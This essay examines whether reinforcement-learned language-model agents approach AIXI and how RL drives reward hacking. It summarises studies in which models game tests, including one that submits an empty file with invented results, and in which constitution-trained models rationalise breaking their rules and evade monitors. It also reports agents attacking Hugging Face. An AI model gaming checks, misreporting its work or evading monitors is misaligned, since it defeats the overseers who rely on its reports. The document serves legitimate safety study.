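In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on selected examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the network more likely to produce outputs that earn a high score. The score may come from people choosing the answer they prefer, from an automatic check such as software tests, or from another language model that judges the output.

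In 2016 LeCun compared prediction to the bulk of a cake, supervised learning to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, the comparison fits modern language models, though reinforcement learning may take more computing for agents than the comparison implies.

AIXI combines a very general predictor with a search for the actions that bring the most reward. In a language-model agent, pretraining supplies something like the predictor, and reinforcement learning adds a tendency to seek reward. Pretraining also gives the agent knowledge that AIXI would have to gather for itself, and gathering it could be fatal. A language model controlling the office robot would have read about water and electricity before it first used a mop. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on the *AI Safety Gridworlds* environments.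 On Island Navigation, where the agent has to stay out of the water, four models scored between about 44 and 46 without training on it, compared with an estimated maximum of about 45.

MuZero and Dreamer keep their world models in separate networks. A language-model agent uses one network for everything, but it can predict in writing what would happen if it deleted a file, compare that with another plan, and then act. These predictions serve as a rough world model. The agent's reinforcement learning is usually closer to the model-free kind, since it strengthens whole attempts that scored well. *RL in Name Only* criticises a common way of describing this training, in which the state of the world is just the text the model has produced so far. That leaves a decision problem so degenerate that it hardly needs reinforcement learning methods. The criticism fits a model answering a maths question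 better than an agent running commands, because the agent also receives the commands' results, which it didn't write.

An evolutionary loop adds selection. It can favour agents that exploit a test even when nobody changes the network's weights.

No single component of a language model holds its goal. The prompt states a task, the developers' written rules shape some of the training, and the reward determines which behaviours training reinforces. So engineers can't take out a reward predictor and test it on pictures of misplaced coins, as they could with a planning agent.

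### The claim that strong agents approach AIXI

AIXI Labs is a small London non-profit founded by Cole Wyeth, with Marcus Hutter as research director and Aram Ebtekar as founding research scientist. In its announcement, the lab says it believes that long-horizon agents that keep learning by reinforcement converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. If so, the arguments about AIXI tampering with its reward would become forecasts about real agents, and remedies such as Golden Handcuffs would be worth adapting for them. The lab plans to test the risks that the theory predicts and to build practical safeguards.

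The founders say that the claim needs to be more rigorous and that they are unsure how closely, or by what route, agents would converge. They don't know how best to model an agent that reasons about itself while it improves, or how limited computing power interacts with a preference for simple hypotheses. They also leave open how an ideal predictor should rescale probabilities that add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter showed that an AIXI variant that predicts its own actions can fail without such rescaling, so "some version of AIXI" covers agents that behave quite differently.

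Wyeth provisionally holds a more modest position, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This position doesn't require real agents to converge on anything, and it is easier to defend. AIXI's environments also include mistakes that an agent can't recover from, which textbook reinforcement learning often assumes don't exist. Wyeth admits that his earlier view of what language models couldn't do has mostly failed to predict events, and he now thinks superintelligence may arrive quite soon.

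In the discussion below the announcement, the lab's side called language models the best approximation of AIXI known so far. It added that it would not advocate using reinforcement learning to make them more like AIXI, and might well advocate against it.

### Reward as a signal

One commenter on the announcement finds it plausible that someone could define a series of agents that converge to something like AIXI, but much less clear that the agents developers actually build, with the methods they use, will do so.

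The commenter's reason is that AIXI solves a different problem. AIXI treats reward as the quantity to maximise, whereas a developer uses reward to tell an agent what behaviour is wanted, and will change the method if the agent doesn't learn this from it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) assume that the designers can tell whether the world is in a good state, and still conclude that the agent will intervene in how its reward is provided. The commenter finds this unsurprising, because nobody designed such learners to attend to what the reward was supposed to convey.

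Developers have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in separate episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. A judge can assess one bounded piece of work more easily than a year of activity. Pretraining on human text may also make it easier to predict how the agent will apply a lesson to new cases. The commenter expects these features to last because they help developers convey what they want, and thinks theorists should study agents that try to learn a person's wishes. To argue convincingly for convergence, one would need to show a series of agents that get steadily better at learning those wishes until one stops responding to the signal.

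This is a good objection to assuming that current systems behave like AIXI, but it is weaker as a forecast. Developers want agents that understand them, but they also want agents that can run long projects, and the longer a project lasts, the harder it is to judge. The commenter's argument implies that developers will hold back from such projects until they can reliably convey their intentions, but a company may not hold back if it expects a rival to go ahead.

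### Byrnes on imitation

Byrnes argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026) that imitative learning still shapes today's language models more than reinforcement learning does. Three days later, in the FAQ, he called reinforcement learning with search a terrifying way to build AGI.

Part of the argument is that reinforcement learning supplies much less information than imitation. When a model imitates text, it can learn from every token. But if it makes an attempt of 10,000 tokens and an automatic check returns "pass" or "fail", the check supplies at most one bit. Byrnes estimates that reinforcement learning could use half the computing in a training run and supply only about 0.01% of the information. Raising a model's success rate from 0.1% to 90% matters enormously in practice, but this 900-fold increase takes only about 10 bits. In his made-up example,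 imitation had already supplied 322 bits to get the model to 0.1%.

Byrnes also points to the reasoning that models write before they answer. Rewarding only the final answer gives a model no reason to keep that reasoning readable, so under heavy reinforcement learning it should drift away from ordinary language, but most of it is still legible. One commenter replied that legible reasoning can leave out what determined the answer, which is a problem for overseers and for Byrnes's inference.

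Byrnes concludes that more reinforcement learning dilutes the niceness that language models pick up from human text. Imitating humans can also pass on their faults. Microsoft's Bing-Sydney chatbot, which he says had no reinforcement learning, showed recognisably human jealousy and spite in 2023.

The strongest reply in the comments is that bits are a poor measure of danger. Most of the information in a model is facts about the world, while changing its goal might take very little information. Byrnes conceded that he can't work out from first principles how quickly the niceness would dilute. He still sees little comfort here, because if a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning already causes obvious trouble, larger amounts should cause more.

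*Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, from August, matches each kind of training to a typical fault.

| What training rewards | Typical fault | Byrnes's label |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Any human vice in the data | "Seven deadly sins" |
| Approval from people | Flattery | "Glazing" |
| Passing an automatic check | Satisfying the check by any means | "Literal genie" |
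| Approval from another language model | Deceiving the judge where it is easily confused | "Trickster" |

A model that has had several kinds of training may show different faults depending on which kind of test it seems to be facing. As one reader objected, the last three rows seem to describe the same problem, an overseer whose score doesn't match what people want. But the rows still help a tester decide what to look for.

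### How reward hacking changes with reinforcement learning

Researchers usually call specification gaming and reward tampering in language models "reward hacking". Comparing finished commercial models reveals little about what causes reward hacking, because developers rarely disclose in full how they trained them. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) therefore used models from late 2024, the last generation before reinforcement learning with automatic checks became standard, so that any hacking would come from the study's own training.

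*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step computer tasks that had both an honest solution and a shortcut. The most useful comparison is between two models that DeepSeek built from the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on examples after pretraining, took a shortcut 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the checking program, found that the program never opened the classifier's file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

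The two models also differ in other parts of their later training, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't account for the gap. Heavy commercial training doesn't always lead to hacking, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts in the standard tasks. But models with hacking rates near zero hacked more often on harder versions of the tasks.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) followed the same models through training. On a separate set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate rose from 4% before the study's training to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. The models had learned to hack in a different environment, so the behavior spread beyond the flawed check on which they had learned it.

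A small calculation shows why difficulty matters so much. Suppose developers maximise expected reward minus λ times the divergence from the pretrained model, as in the objective for staying close to a demonstrated policy. The best policy then gives each possible attempt a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × exp(reward/λ).

A smaller λ means stronger reinforcement learning. In this made-up case, an attempt earns 1 if it passes the check, honestly or not, and 0 otherwise. The pretrained model hacks 0.1% of the time on both tasks.

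| Task and outcome | Before | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, honest pass | 10% | 93% | 99% |
| Easy task, hack | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Hard task, honest pass | 0.01% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Hard task, hack | 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

On the easy task, stronger training hardly affects hacking, because honest solutions were already more common and training multiplies both by the same factor. On the hard task, stronger training makes hacking the dominant behavior. A developer who tested only easy tasks would conclude that the training was safe.

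The same formula illustrates the dispute about AIXI on a small scale. If hacks and honest solutions earn equal rewards, the pretrained model's preference between them survives training of any strength. But suppose an honest attempt passes 90% of the time, a hack always passes, and the pretrained model favours honesty by 100 to 1. At λ = 0.1, honesty still leads by about 37 to 1. At λ = 0.01, where the pressure for reward is stronger, hacking leads by about 220 to 1. Imitation therefore protects the agent only while λ is large enough relative to the extra reward from hacking. Real training only approximates this formula, and it also carries habits from one task to another.

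Developers might hope to protect a model by first teaching it good principles. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tried this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available reasoning model. They trained versions of it on a short constitution, which included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking those rules.

After the original model was trained in coding environments with exploitable checks, its hacking rate on one set of impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The versions that had learned the constitution also learned to hack, but they kept some of its benefit on unfamiliar written tasks, where they still hacked less than the original.

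In a second experiment, training rewarded harmful answers only when the request was disguised as a maths problem. The original model's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Its rate hardly changed for the same kind of request in plain words, where training penalised compliance. The effect of training therefore depends on which answers are rewarded as well as on the amount of training. With the constitution, the rate for disguised requests rose more slowly, reaching 60% after 60 steps, but after 120 steps it was about the same as without it.

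The constitution also changed how the models explained themselves. The models trained on it gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers. Monitors also caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' hacks in the coding tests. This is discouraging evidence on goal stability, because the models could still reason about their rules and used that ability to get around them.

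### What each view has to explain

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed motivated mainly by understanding how their test was scored, rather than by stealing the answers.

Agents' interest in the scoring process, separate from the task, fits what the argument from AIXI predicted in 2022, as does the rise in hacking with reinforcement learning. Supporters of the argument still have to explain why many capable agents do the work honestly when they can, and why one leading model took no shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks. AIXI Labs could answer that its claim concerns agents that keep learning over long periods, which today's agents mostly don't do. That is fair, but it also means that current evidence can do little to confirm convergence. Testing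 the claim would require some measure of how close an agent is to AIXI and an account of what should change as it gets closer.

The view of reward as a signal accounts well for the disguised requests, where the model learned the odd rule that its judge rewarded. It also fits Thaman's finding that simple precautions, such as removing the grader's files from the agent's reach, cut exploits by 88% without reducing success at the tasks. The view has more difficulty explaining the spread of hacking in *Countdown-Code*, where the reward led the model to learn a general lesson that nobody intended. The July attack also casts doubt on how secure the scoring of capable agents is. A defender of the view can hope that developers will improve their signals, but we learn little about the agents from that hope.

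Byrnes described the dilution of niceness in June 2025, before these experiments appeared, and their results broadly support him. His August essay classifies the July attack as a "literal genie" case, but he wrote it after the attack, so the match is weaker evidence. His views fit less well with how capable imitation has turned out to be. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the Doom Debates podcast, he said that if forced to guess beforehand, he would have underestimated what language models can now do. The four faults he describes also occur together more than his table suggests. In the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced the bad behaviour, and the models' excuses for it seem to have come from the character they had learned beforehand.

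A sharper test would start from one pretrained model and vary only the amount of reinforcement learning, using tasks that can be solved honestly but where hacking earns slightly more reward. If agents approach AIXI, they should eventually hack even on easy tasks. If imitation dominates, the change should be slow to come, but the calculation above suggests that it could then be abrupt. Repairing the check halfway through training would show whether the agents follow the new signal or look for another way to exploit it. The experiment doesn't need a frontier model, and AIXI Labs is recruiting researchers to run experiments on language-model agents.

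Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say which part of training led to the July attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of that data and measuring how the models' behaviour changes, which only the developer can currently do.
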